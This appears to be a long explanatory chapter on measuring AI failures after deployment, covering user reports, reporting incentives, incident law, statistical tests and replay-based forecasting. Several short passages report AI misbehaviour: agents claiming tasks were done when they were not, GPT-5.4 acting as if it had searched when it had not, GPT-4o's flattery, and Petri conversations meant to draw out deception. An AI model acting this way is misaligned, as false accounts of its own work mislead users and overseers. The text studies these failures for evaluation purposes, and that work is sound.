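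A bounty may also change which failures people report. Even without one, some users in April 2025 provoked GPT-4o into bad replies and posted the results. These attempts can expose real weaknesses, but they are closer to active testing than to reports from ordinary use. A shop that pays for them will learn more about what its chatbot can be made to do and less about what usually happens to customers.

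Rewards are harder to design when nobody can check a report. For example, only a grieving user may know whether a chatbot's advice left them feeling worse. A 2025 workshop abstract on mechanism design, also titled *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, treats rewards for high-quality reports as an open problem and describes early work on a model of how users would respond to such rewards.

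One partial answer, from research on crowdsourcing, is to compare people's reports with one another. *Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) proposes a way of paying people for measurements, reviews and similar tasks that is meant to compensate them for their effort while discouraging random answers.

In *A Tunable Incentive Mechanism for Binary Aggregation Without Verification*, Chen and Golab (2026) studied a simpler scheme for yes-or-no questions. People who vote with the majority share a reward, and the rest share a penalty. Each person can either examine the case carefully or give whichever answer seemed more likely beforehand. Chen and Golab looked for ratios of reward to penalty that would make careful examination worthwhile.

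In one example, four of ten people didn't examine the case, and the default ratio failed but a different one worked. In another, five of eleven people were careless, the careful ones were wrong 45% of the time, and no ratio worked. Chen and Golab point out that this is a limitation of their scheme and doesn't prove that every scheme would fail. They assume that most people are careful and that nobody colludes.

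These assumptions are doubtful for AI failures, which may be rare. If 99% of the chatbot's replies are correct, reviewers can answer "correct" every time without reading anything and always agree with one another. A conversation also usually has only one customer, so nobody else can confirm what she says unless the shop shows other people the transcript. The shop is then doing active evaluation, because it is choosing cases for people to assess, and it has to pay for several assessments of each case.

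### Anonymity and legal protection

Letting people report anonymously can reduce the retaliation they expect, with little burden on the organisation. But the organisation can't easily ask an anonymous reporter for more details, pay them a reward, or tell whether two reports came from the same person. Anonymous reporters also face less risk if they lie. Leaving a name off the report gives little protection if only three employees saw the conversation. Including the transcript, time, location and details about the reporter makes a report more useful but also makes its writer easier to identify.

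An independent intermediary can reduce this conflict by learning who the reporter is but not telling the organisation. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, one of the inspirations for Dai and colleagues' proposal, works roughly this way. NASA receives the reports and removes identifying details before passing the information on.

Whistleblower laws make retaliation illegal, which reduces the risk of reporting but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose an employee thinks reporting a failure gives her a 20% chance of losing a job worth £50,000 to her. Her expected loss is £10,000, and a law that halved the risk would still leave £5,000. Few people would risk that much to correct a returns policy, but someone might do so to prevent a death. Legal protection will therefore probably produce more reports of serious dangers than of everyday errors.

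The laws that protect whistleblowers also focus on serious matters. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain safety staff at developers of the most advanced AI models when they disclose catastrophic risks or violations of the law. The largest developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. Article 87 of the European Union's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower rules to people who report infringements of the Act. A service desk worker who reports an ordinary chatbot error may get no protection from either law, because the error may be neither catastrophic nor illegal.

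### When companies report on themselves

A duty to report can backfire if the report leads to a penalty. Suppose a company has broken a safety rule, the fine is €100,000, and the regulator has a 20% chance of finding out. Silence costs €20,000 on average, so if reporting brings the full fine, a company that cares only about money will stay silent. Doubling the fine doesn't help, because silence still costs, on average, only a fifth as much as reporting.

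Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when leniency solves this problem. In their model a violator reports if

reduced penalty for reporting ≤ chance of detection × full penalty

With the numbers above, the company will report if reporting costs it €20,000 or less. A 50% discount would still leave a penalty of €50,000, so the regulator has to offer an 80% discount. The discount has to be larger when detection is less likely. If inspectors miss half of all violations, the chance of detection falls to 10% and the reduced penalty can be at most €10,000.

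Leniency on this scale need not encourage violations, because a company that breaks the rule still expects to pay €20,000. It can also save the regulator money. Suppose the regulator oversees 1,000 companies, 100 of which have broken the rule, and each inspection costs €5,000. Without self-reporting, it inspects 20% of the companies, or 200. If all 100 violators report themselves, it inspects 20% of the other 900, or 180, and saves €100,000. But it also has about 80 more penalties to collect, which would cancel the saving if each cost more than €1,250 to process.

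The saving is small because the regulator must keep inspecting companies that report nothing. If it stopped, companies that stayed silent would face no penalty, so none would report and pay even a reduced one. Kaplow and Shavell show that the best scheme always includes some inspections, and that the best inspection rate can even be higher with self-reporting than without it. In this model, reports can reduce the amount of active checking needed, but companies report only if the checking continues.

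Self-reporting saves less when the authority would watch everyone anyway. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of police posted at a roadside, who would still have to be there even if some drivers admitted to speeding. Similarly, an automated classifier that scans every chatbot conversation costs about the same to run however many failures the chatbot's supplier reports. Self-reporting should save more when it replaces expensive human investigations.

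Kaplow and Shavell also give reasons why violators stay silent in practice. The discount for reporting may be too small, which they thought was common. Some violators underestimate the chance of detection or the size of the penalty, while others have good reason to think the authority won't catch them. A company may also not know that it has broken a rule. This seems especially likely with AI, because a supplier may not know that its system has failed unless a user complains or the supplier tests it.

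Kaplow and Shavell suggest that employers could likewise treat staff who admit misconduct more leniently than staff who are caught. A hospital could do this for a doctor who reports that she signed a wrong AI-drafted note. If she expects the same discipline whether she reports the mistake or someone else discovers it, she has little reason to speak up unless discovery is almost certain.

### Reporting laws in 2026

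The EU's AI Act combines mandatory reports by companies with voluntary complaints. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, while Article 85 lets anyone complain to an authority about a suspected breach of the Act. According to a recital reproduced on the AI Act Explorer, serious incidents include malfunctions that lead to:

- death or serious damage to health;
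- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious damage to property or the environment.

A chatbot that occasionally gives the wrong returns period falls outside this list, so even perfect compliance with Article 73 would reveal little about how often AI systems make ordinary errors.

It is less clear when the duty to report takes practical effect. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. The new deadlines are December 2027 for most uses the Act lists as high-risk and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. But Digital Policy Alert lists the Act's monitoring and incident-reporting duties as in force from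 2 August 2026. The duty to report may therefore already apply formally but have little effect until the other high-risk rules apply.

The Omnibus also changes who receives some of the reports. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office, part of the European Commission, will supervise systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI within very large online platforms and search engines. The office will also receive serious-incident reports about them. A single recipient may more easily spot the same fault in several countries, but only if companies report it.

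The main American state laws apply to far fewer companies. SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering them. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require similar developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Both laws again cover severe incidents, so neither is designed to count everyday failures.

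A duty to report what a company discovers can also discourage it from looking. The company can avoid having to disclose an incident by not running the test that might uncover it, which lowers *d* as well as *q*. The AI Act partly addresses this by also requiring providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. Whether that is enough depends on whether regulators check how good the monitoring is, because a provider could meet a loosely worded duty with tests that rarely find anything.

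## What a body of reports can and cannot show

In the earlier example of a biased loan model, none of the 550 refused applicants in the second group could tell whether the model had treated them unfairly. But if enough applicants from both groups complained to the same place, someone could compare the groups' complaints and might see a pattern. Whether that pattern is evidence of bias depends on who complains and how readily, which the complaints alone can't show.

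### Pooling reports

Aggregated individual reporting, the pooling scheme mentioned earlier, is a proposal for making such comparisons routine. Dai, Raji and colleagues argued for it at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. It has three components:

- people affected by a particular AI system report specific experiences with it;
- an administrator combines the reports over time to work out how the system behaves;
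- some findings lead the administrator to act, for example by withdrawing an update.

A complaints desk that settles each case and moves on has only the first component. If a shop refunds forty customers one by one, each gets a fair result, but the shop may never notice that thirty of them had asked about sale items. Public AI incident databases don't qualify either, because they mostly collect news events about many different systems. Dai, Raji and colleagues knew of no public scheme in mainstream use for AI that had all three components.

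The administrator could be the system's developer, an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, or an outsider, such as a regulator or charity. A developer knows when it changed the system and can fix it, but can also ignore the findings or keep them secret. An outsider can publish the findings or go to court, but it knows little beyond what the reports contain and may run out of money. UberCheats, a browser extension once praised as a tool for outside auditing, no longer exists.

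Dai, Raji and colleagues argue for pooling reports by contrasting two American reporting systems. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) collects reports of health problems after vaccination. Officials look for problems that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, and they have discovered several side effects this way. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) forwards each complaint to the company concerned. Dai, Raji and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, insights from its complaint database have not led to further enforcement or legislation. They blame the focus on individual cases rather than the data, since academics who analysed the complaints together did find worrying trends.

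The bureau describes its work differently. CFPB's *How we share complaint data* lists supervising companies, enforcing the law and writing rules among the uses of its complaint analysis. CFPB's *Your voices help drive our work* calls complaints "an essential component" of how the bureau sets priorities, and CFPB's *Four million complaints more than just a milestone* describes them as a guide to where enforcement may be needed. The bureau has an interest in telling consumers that their complaints matter, but outsiders partly agree. Littwin (2016) judged the bureau "particularly strong on the regulatory function". *Consumer Complaint Process Database* (2025), from the advocacy group Consumer Federation of America, links some of the more than $20 billion that the bureau has won for consumers directly to individual complaints.

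The claim that complaints led to no enforcement therefore looks too strong. But general statements like these don't show how often a case began with a pattern across many complaints rather than with a few serious ones. The contrast with VAERS may be more of emphasis than of kind.

### Comparing a group's share of reports with its share of users

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) shows when a group's share of reports is evidence that a system harms that group more often than others.

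The loan model assesses 1,000 applicants from each group and refuses 400 in the first and 550 in the second. Suppose one in ten refused applicants in each group complains. The lender receives 40 complaints from the first group and 55 from the second. The second group makes up 50% of applicants but sends 58% of complaints, so it is over-represented by a factor of 1.16. Its refusal rate of 55% is also 1.16 times the average of 47.5%, so the complaints reflect the disparity accurately.

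They do so only because refused applicants in both groups complain at the same rate. If one in five refused applicants in the first group complained, that group would send 80 complaints and the second group still 55. The second group's share of complaints would fall to 41%, and the model would appear biased against the first group instead of the second.

To deal with this, Dai, Gradu and colleagues use the *report-to-incidence ratio*, the number of reports divided by the number of failures. It equals the report sensitivity *s* if nobody makes false reports, and false reports raise it. Let *ρ* be the ratio for all users and *ρ*_G the ratio for group G, with *p* and *p*_G the corresponding failure rates. The argument has three steps.

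1. The number of reports per use is *ρ* × *p* for everyone and *ρ*_G × *p*_G in the group.
2. A group that reports at twice the average rate supplies twice its share of the reports. In general,

   (G's share of reports) ÷ (G's share of users) = (*ρ*_G × *p*_G) ÷ (*ρ* × *p*)

3. Suppose the group is over-represented by at least *β*, and its report-to-incidence ratio is at most *b* times the average. Then *β* ≤ *b* × (*p*_G ÷ *p*), and therefore

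   *p*_G ÷ *p* ≥ *β* ÷ *b*

The left-hand side of the last line is the group's *relative risk*, which is how often the system fails the group compared with the average. Suppose a group's share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of users, and nobody thinks its report-to-incidence ratio is more than 1.25 times the average. Its relative risk is then at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4, so the system fails the group at least 40% more often than average.

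The result is only as reliable as the value of *b*, which has to come from a source other than the reports. If the group's ratio might be 1.75 times the average, the minimum relative risk falls to 1, and the reports are not evidence of extra harm.

The comparison also misses some kinds of harm. A group that suffers many failures but rarely complains won't be over-represented in the reports. No group will be over-represented if the system fails everyone equally often, so the comparison wouldn't flag a chatbot that gives every customer the wrong returns period. A group that makes up more than half of users can never be over-represented by a factor of 2, even if it sends every report.

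Dai, Gradu and colleagues also show how to estimate a group's failure rate from its over-representation in reports, but this requires stronger assumptions about how often people report. Suppose users send one report per 100 people on average, and one group sends 1.5. If 1% of the people in that group who suffered no failure report anyway, and 2% of those who suffered one report it, then half the group must have suffered a failure. But if 6% of those who suffered a failure report it, the same 1.5 reports imply a failure rate of only 10%.

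### Testing as reports arrive

An administrator would want to check for over-representation after every report, to catch problems early. With an ordinary statistical test, each check adds another chance of a false alarm, and over a long enough period one becomes almost certain. Dai, Gradu and colleagues therefore use *sequential tests*, which allow constant checking.

The version they favour works like a series of bets. Imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets that a group is over-represented by more than *β*. The group makes up 10% of users and *β* is 2, so the gambler is betting that it sends more than 20% of reports. In a simplified version, each report from the group multiplies the gambler's money by 1.4, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.9. If the group sends exactly 20% of reports, the average multiplier is

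0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1

so the gambler can't expect to profit. If the group sends fewer, the gambler can expect to lose money.

A gambler in a game like this has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever turning £1 into £290, however long the game goes on. The administrator can therefore run a separate game for each of 29 groups and flag a group when its gambler reaches £290. The chance of ever flagging a group that isn't over-represented by more than *β* is at most 29 ÷ 290, or 10%. The full method also adjusts the size of each bet based on earlier reports.

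If the group really sends half of all reports, the gambler in this example typically reaches £290 after about 50 reports. With only one group to test, the target would be £10, which takes about 20 reports. Testing more groups delays the alarm, but the delay grows slowly with the number of groups. With 1,000 groups, the alarm would take about 80 reports.

The guarantee covers false alarms about who sends the reports, but not false alarms about harm. If a newspaper article prompts young customers to complain, the test may correctly flag them as over-represented in the reports even though the chatbot treats them no worse than anyone else.

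### Replaying the vaccine reports

Dai, Gradu and colleagues tried the method on a problem doctors had already discovered. COVID-19 vaccines slightly raise the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mainly in young men. They ran the test on VAERS reports that mentioned myocarditis after a COVID-19 vaccine, in order of arrival. The 29 groups were combinations of sex and age. The researchers estimated each group's share of the vaccinated population from government figures, set *β* at 2 and allowed a 10% chance of a false alarm.

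The betting-style test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports, around when regulators authorised a vaccine for children aged 12 to 15. With *β* at 3, it flagged the young men on 5 April, after 80 reports. Dai, Gradu and colleagues also shuffled the reports into 100 random orders, and in about 80 of these orders the test flagged at least one group within the first 100 reports.

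The result is encouraging, but the researchers knew which complaint to look for. They suggest that case studies doctors published in early 2021 could have led an administrator to choose myocarditis. If so, attentive doctors would have noticed the problem first, and the test would have identified who was most at risk.

The test could instead cover many kinds of complaint at once. In the simplified game, testing 1,000 kinds of complaint for all 29 groups would raise the target to £290,000 and the number of reports needed from about 50 to about 110. That increase seems manageable for a common problem. A bigger obstacle is that someone has to define the kinds of complaint beforehand, which is hard for failures nobody has thought of.

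VAERS is also a better source than most AI developers have. It combines voluntary reports from patients with mandatory ones from manufacturers and health professionals, and the government publishes figures on who has been vaccinated. A chatbot's operator may not know its users' ages, and without them it can't calculate what share of users are in any age group.

A second experiment shows how much reporting behaviour matters. Dai, Gradu and colleagues used 2019 data on mortgage applications to three large American lenders, divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted a refusal as harm if the applicant's debts were low relative to income. The data contained no complaints, so the researchers simulated complaints in three ways. The table shows the average results over 100 random orders with *β* at 1.6. The quick test is an approximate version that needs fewer reports but has a weaker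 guarantee.

| Who complains about a refusal | Betting-style test: complaints before first alarm | True relative risk of flagged group | Quick test: complaints before first alarm | True relative risk of flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with low debts | 4,157 | 1.82 | 886 | 1.68 |
| Everyone refused | 2,714 | 1.75 | 586 | 1.69 |
| Mostly applicants with high debts | 1,688 | 1.71 | 271 | 1.05 |

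When the people with the weakest grounds for complaint complained most, the alarm came sooner, but the flagged group was less severely harmed. The quick test's relative risk of 1.05 would mean that the flagged groups were hardly worse off than average. However, it is inconsistent with the 1.47 and 1.58 that the same test produced at *β* = 1.4 and *β* = 1.8, so it may be a fluke or a misprint.

The betting-style test performed better than its proof guarantees. In the last row, one group's report-to-incidence ratio was 2.7 times the average. With *b* at 2.7 and *β* at 1.6, the proof guarantees only that the relative risk is at least 0.6, which is no evidence of harm. A real administrator would see the alarm but wouldn't know which row of the table applied.

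### Estimating reporting rates from duplicates

If administrators knew how readily each group reports problems, they could correct for the differences. City governments have a similar difficulty when residents report fallen trees or potholes, because a neighbourhood with few reports may have few hazards or few people who report them. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2024) used duplicate reports of the same incident to estimate reporting rates in New York and Chicago without any independent record of what had happened.

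Once one resident has reported a fallen tree, the city knows the tree is there, so any later reports of it show how often people in that neighbourhood report a hazard known to exist. Suppose that, after the first report, residents report a fallen tree again once a day on average in one neighbourhood and once every five days in another. If they reported at the same rate before then, the first report also took about one day in the first neighbourhood and five days in the second. If a hazard lasts only five days, the chance that nobody reports it is under 1% in the first neighbourhood and about 37% in the second.

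Liu, Bhandaram and Garg found large differences in reporting between neighbourhoods that corresponded to socioeconomic disparities. The method works only if an agency records duplicate reports and lets researchers see them, so the study covered only agencies that publish this data. The simple version above also assumes that a first report doesn't change how readily other people report. If residents can see that someone has already reported a tree, they may not report it too, as in the volunteer's dilemma.

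The paper also suggests using the method for software bugs, since many people can meet the same bug and report it publicly. The method fits private chatbot conversations poorly. Many people can see a fallen tree in the street, but usually only one customer sees a chatbot's wrong answer, so nobody else can report it if that customer doesn't.

The shop could treat the fault itself as the incident. After one customer complains that the chatbot gives fourteen days for returns, later complaints about the same error would count as duplicates. But the chatbot may answer some customers correctly, so the number of duplicates depends on how many received the wrong answer and how readily they complain. To separate the two, the shop would have to search its transcripts for the wrong answer, which is active evaluation. Duplicates should be a better measure of how readily people complain when the AI output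 is public, such as an automated summary that thousands of people see.

### Trends in incident counts

Even if nobody knows the report sensitivity, a change in the number of reports might show whether a system is getting better or worse. If there are no false reports,

growth in reports = growth in *N* × growth in *p* × growth in *s*

where each growth figure is the later value divided by the earlier one. Suppose the shop's complaints double from 40 to 80 a month while its conversations increase from 100,000 to 150,000. Complaints per conversation have then risen by a third. This could mean that the chatbot fails more often, or that a newspaper story about it has led more customers to check its answers and complain. If *s* had stayed the same, its unknown value would have cancelled out and the shop could have blamed the chatbot.

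Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, apply this reasoning to public counts of AI incidents. They estimate growth in harm and growth in exposure separately, then classify each problem by whether exposure and harm per use are each rising. They label a problem "unclassifiable" when the evidence is too weak.

Driverless cars show why reports should be compared with exposure, in this case miles driven. American crash reports involving these cars rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. But Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so reported crashes fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The crash count is unusually good because companies must report these crashes by law. The mileage is less certain because part of it comes from Waymo's public announcements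 and guesses about its market share. Even so, the crash rate would have risen only if the cars had driven fewer than about 108 million miles in 2025.

News-based counts are much less reliable. Mengesha and colleagues looked for cases in which chatbots had encouraged or failed to discourage suicide or self-harm among users in the United States. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025 in the OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which collects news articles automatically. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

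Publicity can inflate this monitor's incident count. Its software groups articles into events within a four-day window, so a story that stays in the news for months can appear as several incidents. In the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers' submissions and human editors, a single entry can instead represent many harmful conversations. The database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations behind them rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of this increase came from two entries that each described a broad pattern rather than a single case.

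Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimated this harm without using reports. OpenAI had published the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, as well as test results showing how often its models responded badly. The researchers combined these figures with estimates of chatbot use, applying OpenAI's rates to every company's chatbots. They estimated that conversations in which users sought support about suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while bad responses rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. That would mean the share of these conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about a third.

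That fall in harm per use is essentially OpenAI's own test result. If OpenAI's tests are easier than real conversations, or if other companies' chatbots improved less, the fall may be much smaller. The paper's calculation, which makes a rough allowance for uncertainty in the inputs, gives a 59% chance that exposure rose while harm per use fell, a 10% chance that both rose and a 32% chance that the trend can't be classified. The paper concludes that measuring harms this private requires surveys and data from the companies, because individual reports can't measure them.

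### Mining social media

People also describe AI failures where nobody asked for reports. For *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues searched 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for descriptions of harm from AI. The researchers, most of them at Google, used a Google language model to pick out about 575,000 relevant posts and sort them into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The model derived the categories from the posts, so nobody had to decide in advance what to look for.

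The main advantage over the vaccine replay is that reports can reveal harms experts haven't listed. One subcategory was grief over the loss of an AI companion, which Rowe and colleagues didn't find in any of the expert lists of AI harms they reviewed. About 8,500 posts described this grief, with surges in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. Both surges were visible within days. The method can also pick up complaints from people who never used the system, such as patients whose doctors had entered their details into a chatbot.

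The filter makes mistakes, however. Rowe and colleagues checked 50 posts it had selected and 50 it had rejected, and found that about 30% of the selected posts weren't about AI harm. They report that the filter caught 97% of the relevant posts, but that figure comes from this evenly split sample. In the full collection, rejected posts outnumber selected ones by roughly nine to one. The reported figures imply that about one of the 50 rejected posts was relevant. At that rate, the filter would have caught only about 80% of the relevant posts in the full collection. Because this estimate depends on a single post, the true figure could be well above or below 80%.

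Many of the posts also don't report failures. The researchers deliberately included posts about fears of AI if the writer seemed distressed, and they put 45% of the posts in a category for user frustration, much of it routine. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, so some people's problems will hardly appear.

The posts also cannot show how common a failure is. The number of posts about AI harm rose over the eighteen months, but so did the use of AI, and Reddit has no record of how often people used each system without trouble. Rowe and colleagues partly deal with this by tracking each subcategory as a share of all harm posts, but a subcategory's share can rise because people post less about something else.

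The attention a failure gets on social media also depends on how easily posts can show it. Dai, Raji and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts on Twitter, now X, acted as a crude way of pooling complaints about GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025. At about the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions while using ChatGPT. Those accounts reached national magazines but led to no comparable public response from OpenAI. Dai, Raji and colleagues think this was mainly because the problem was harder to fix, but they speculate that Reddit's long personal stories were also less effective at showing a pattern.

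Some failures never reach social media because the system hides them. Rowe and colleagues found many complaints about AI agents, which carry out tasks such as installing software on a user's behalf. Some agents had failed at a task but reported success. One user wrote that an agent had repeatedly described a system as fully set up when part of it did not exist. The user discovered this only by testing the system.

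## What active testing finds and what it misses

An organisation can test a deployed system as the Reddit user did, but deliberately and repeatedly. It grades each output as a pass or a failure and calculates the share that failed. The grader can be a person, a program that compares outputs with known answers, or a second AI model with written instructions.

The result estimates the failure rate *p* only if the graded cases resemble real use. If the shop's script asks the chatbot fifty questions about returns and two answers are wrong, its failure rate on the test is 4%. The rate may be far lower in real conversations if most customers ask about delivery.

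### Four kinds of active test

| Method | What the evaluator examines | Does it estimate *p* in real use? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | The system's answers to the same list of inputs each time | No, it shows that a failure is possible |
| Simulated users | Conversations in which another AI model plays the user | No, unless the simulated users behave like real ones |
| Replay | A new model's replies to real conversations that an older model had | Yes, as a forecast before release |
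| Random review | Randomly chosen real sessions with the deployed system | Yes, for the sessions reviewers are allowed to see |

The score on a fixed test set can be very far from *p*. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared OpenAI's test results with its models' behaviour in ChatGPT. One of the company's fixed sets, Challenging Prompts, consists of real requests that earlier models handled badly. GPT-5.1 failed on 15.9% of the prompts about hate, but only 38 in every 100,000 of its replies in real use contained hateful content. The set also missed a rise in extremist content from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 real replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, as neither model failed any of the extremism prompts.

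Fixed sets are still useful for comparing versions of a system. If the shop asks the same fifty questions before and after an update and the score drops, the drop can't be due to a change in what customers ask. A fixed set can also include dangerous requests that real users rarely make.

Simulated users can expose failures that appear only after several exchanges. Anthropic's tool Petri generates whole conversations designed to draw out deception and other serious misbehaviour. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) compared Petri's scores for 11 models with the results of replaying ordinary public chats. The two methods agreed on which model was better in 53 of 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's overall score may partly reflect common failures, such as made-up facts. If so, the agreement is weak evidence that either method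 measures rare, serious failures.

### Replaying real conversations

To replay a conversation, an evaluator cuts it off after one of the user's messages and has a new model write the next reply. By replaying a random sample of recent conversations and grading the new replies, the evaluator can forecast how often the new model will fail. After release, the evaluator can check the forecast by applying the same grader to real traffic.

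Williams and colleagues tested replay on 20 kinds of failure, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They looked at cases where the real failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. In the 13 cases where they could compare the two methods, replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, for example forecasting 15 failures per 100,000 replies when the real figure was 10.

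Some of replay's errors were much larger. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Replay predicted this would happen in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live system, which they expect to be able to fix. Changes in what users asked mattered less.

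For GPT-5.4, replay was also no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2. It did better on the failures whose rates changed substantially, but an evaluator doesn't know beforehand which those will be. The researchers also improved their method after GPT-5.4's release, though before they looked at its real failure rates, so the forecasts weren't made entirely in advance.

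Replaying the work of an AI agent is harder, because the new model might delete files or send messages during the test. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools. They then showed a third model a real continuation and a simulated one, and asked which was real. It mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time at first, but 49.5% of the time once the imitator could consult the original session, the code and similar material, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

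### How many cases a rare failure needs

If a system fails in a share *p* of sessions, the chance that *n* randomly chosen sessions contain no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, this has to equal 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

The last step works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. For a 95% chance of seeing a failure, testers therefore need about 300 sessions if it affects 1 session in 100, and about 300,000 if it affects 1 in 100,000. Sheahan and Carroll give the same calculation for their 100,000 replayed chats, which had a 95% chance of including a type of failure that occurs in 0.003% of chats.

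The rule also helps interpret a clean result. If the shop's supervisor reads 300 conversations and finds no failures, she can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero. By the same rule, if the chatbot gets a question wrong 5% of the time, the nightly script has to ask that question 60 times for a 95% chance of catching the error.

Measuring how often a failure occurs takes many more sessions than seeing it once. A sample with three expected failures could easily contain one or six. With 100 expected failures, the count will usually be within about 20% of 100, but this takes 100 ÷ *p* sessions, or 10 million for a failure that occurs in 1 in 100,000 sessions.

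Detecting a new kind of failure may also take more than one example. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. On those assumptions, about 700,000 conversations were enough to detect failures that occur in about 1 in 35,000 conversations. The same sample had a 95% chance of containing a failure as rare as 1 in 230,000, but the audit might have missed it.

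### Reports compared with random review

Suppose people use a system 10 million times a week, and it fails in 1 use in 100,000. That makes 100 failures a week. If users notice 20% of them and report 5% of those they notice, the report sensitivity *s* is 1%, and

expected reports = 10,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 1

The chance of receiving at least one report is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A random review of 10,000 sessions has about a 10% chance of finding a failure. To raise this to 95%, reviewers would have to read 300,000 sessions, which would take 10,000 hours at two minutes per session.

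Suppose the same system has a failure that users can't see but a trained grader can, such as leaving out a warning that any pharmacist would include. Even if this happens in 1% of uses, or 100,000 times a week, the organisation may never receive a report. A grader who reads 300 sessions, which takes ten hours, has a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

| | Rare failure that some users notice | Common failure that users can't see |
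|---|---|---|
| Failure rate (*p*) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Failures per week | 100 | 100,000 |
| Report sensitivity (*s*) | 1% | 0% |
| Chance of at least one report in a week | 63% | 0% |
| Chance that a review of 10,000 sessions finds a failure | 10% | Almost 100% |
| Sessions to review for a 95% chance | 300,000 | 300 |

There is a simple way to compare the two methods for any failure. The expected number of true reports is *N* × *p* × *s*, while a perfect reviewer who reads *n* sessions expects to find *n* × *p* failures. These are equal when

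*n* = *N* × *s*

Because the failure rate cancels out, reports in the first example reveal as many failures as a weekly review of 10,000,000 × 1% = 100,000 sessions would. The shop's chatbot has only 100,000 conversations a month. If customers report 4% of its failures, their complaints reveal as many as a review of 4,000 conversations would, but if they report 0.1%, the supervisor would find as many by reading 100. Reports are therefore most useful for systems with many users and for failures that users can recognise.

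This comparison makes reports look better than they are, because someone still has to pick out the true ones. If users of the larger system send a false report after 1 sound use in 100,000, the one true report arrives with about 100 false ones. In this example, the organisation would also have to wait three weeks for a 95% chance of receiving a true report, by which time the system would have failed about 300 times.

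Reviewers can find more failures by concentrating on sessions where failures are likely. Suppose 80 of the week's 100 rare failures occur in the 100,000 sessions about medicine doses. Reviewers who read 10,000 of those sessions would find eight failures on average, compared with 0.1 in 10,000 sessions drawn from all use. Since they read a tenth of the dose sessions, they can multiply their count by ten to estimate the total in those sessions. But they learn nothing about the other 20 failures, and someone first has to realise that failures are concentrated in sessions about doses.

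### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A developer can sometimes estimate the risk of a failure that never occurs in its tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a model's reply will show a particular behaviour. A query that gets a safe reply in a test might get a dangerous one if thousands of people send it.

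"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" reports that the highest elicitation probabilities (the chances that individual queries produce a given behavior) tend to grow predictably with the number of queries. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries and finds that the top 1 in 100 have at least a 10^−8 chance of producing dangerous instructions, and the top 1 in 1,000 have at least a 10^−4 chance. The exponent has halved, from −8 to −4, for queries that are ten times rarer. If the pattern continues, the top 1 in 10,000 will have at least a 10^−2 chance, and the top 1 in 100,000 at least a 10^−1 chance. The developer would then expect the most dangerous of 100,000 queries to produce dangerous instructions about one time in ten, compared with about one time in 10,000 for the most dangerous query in the test.

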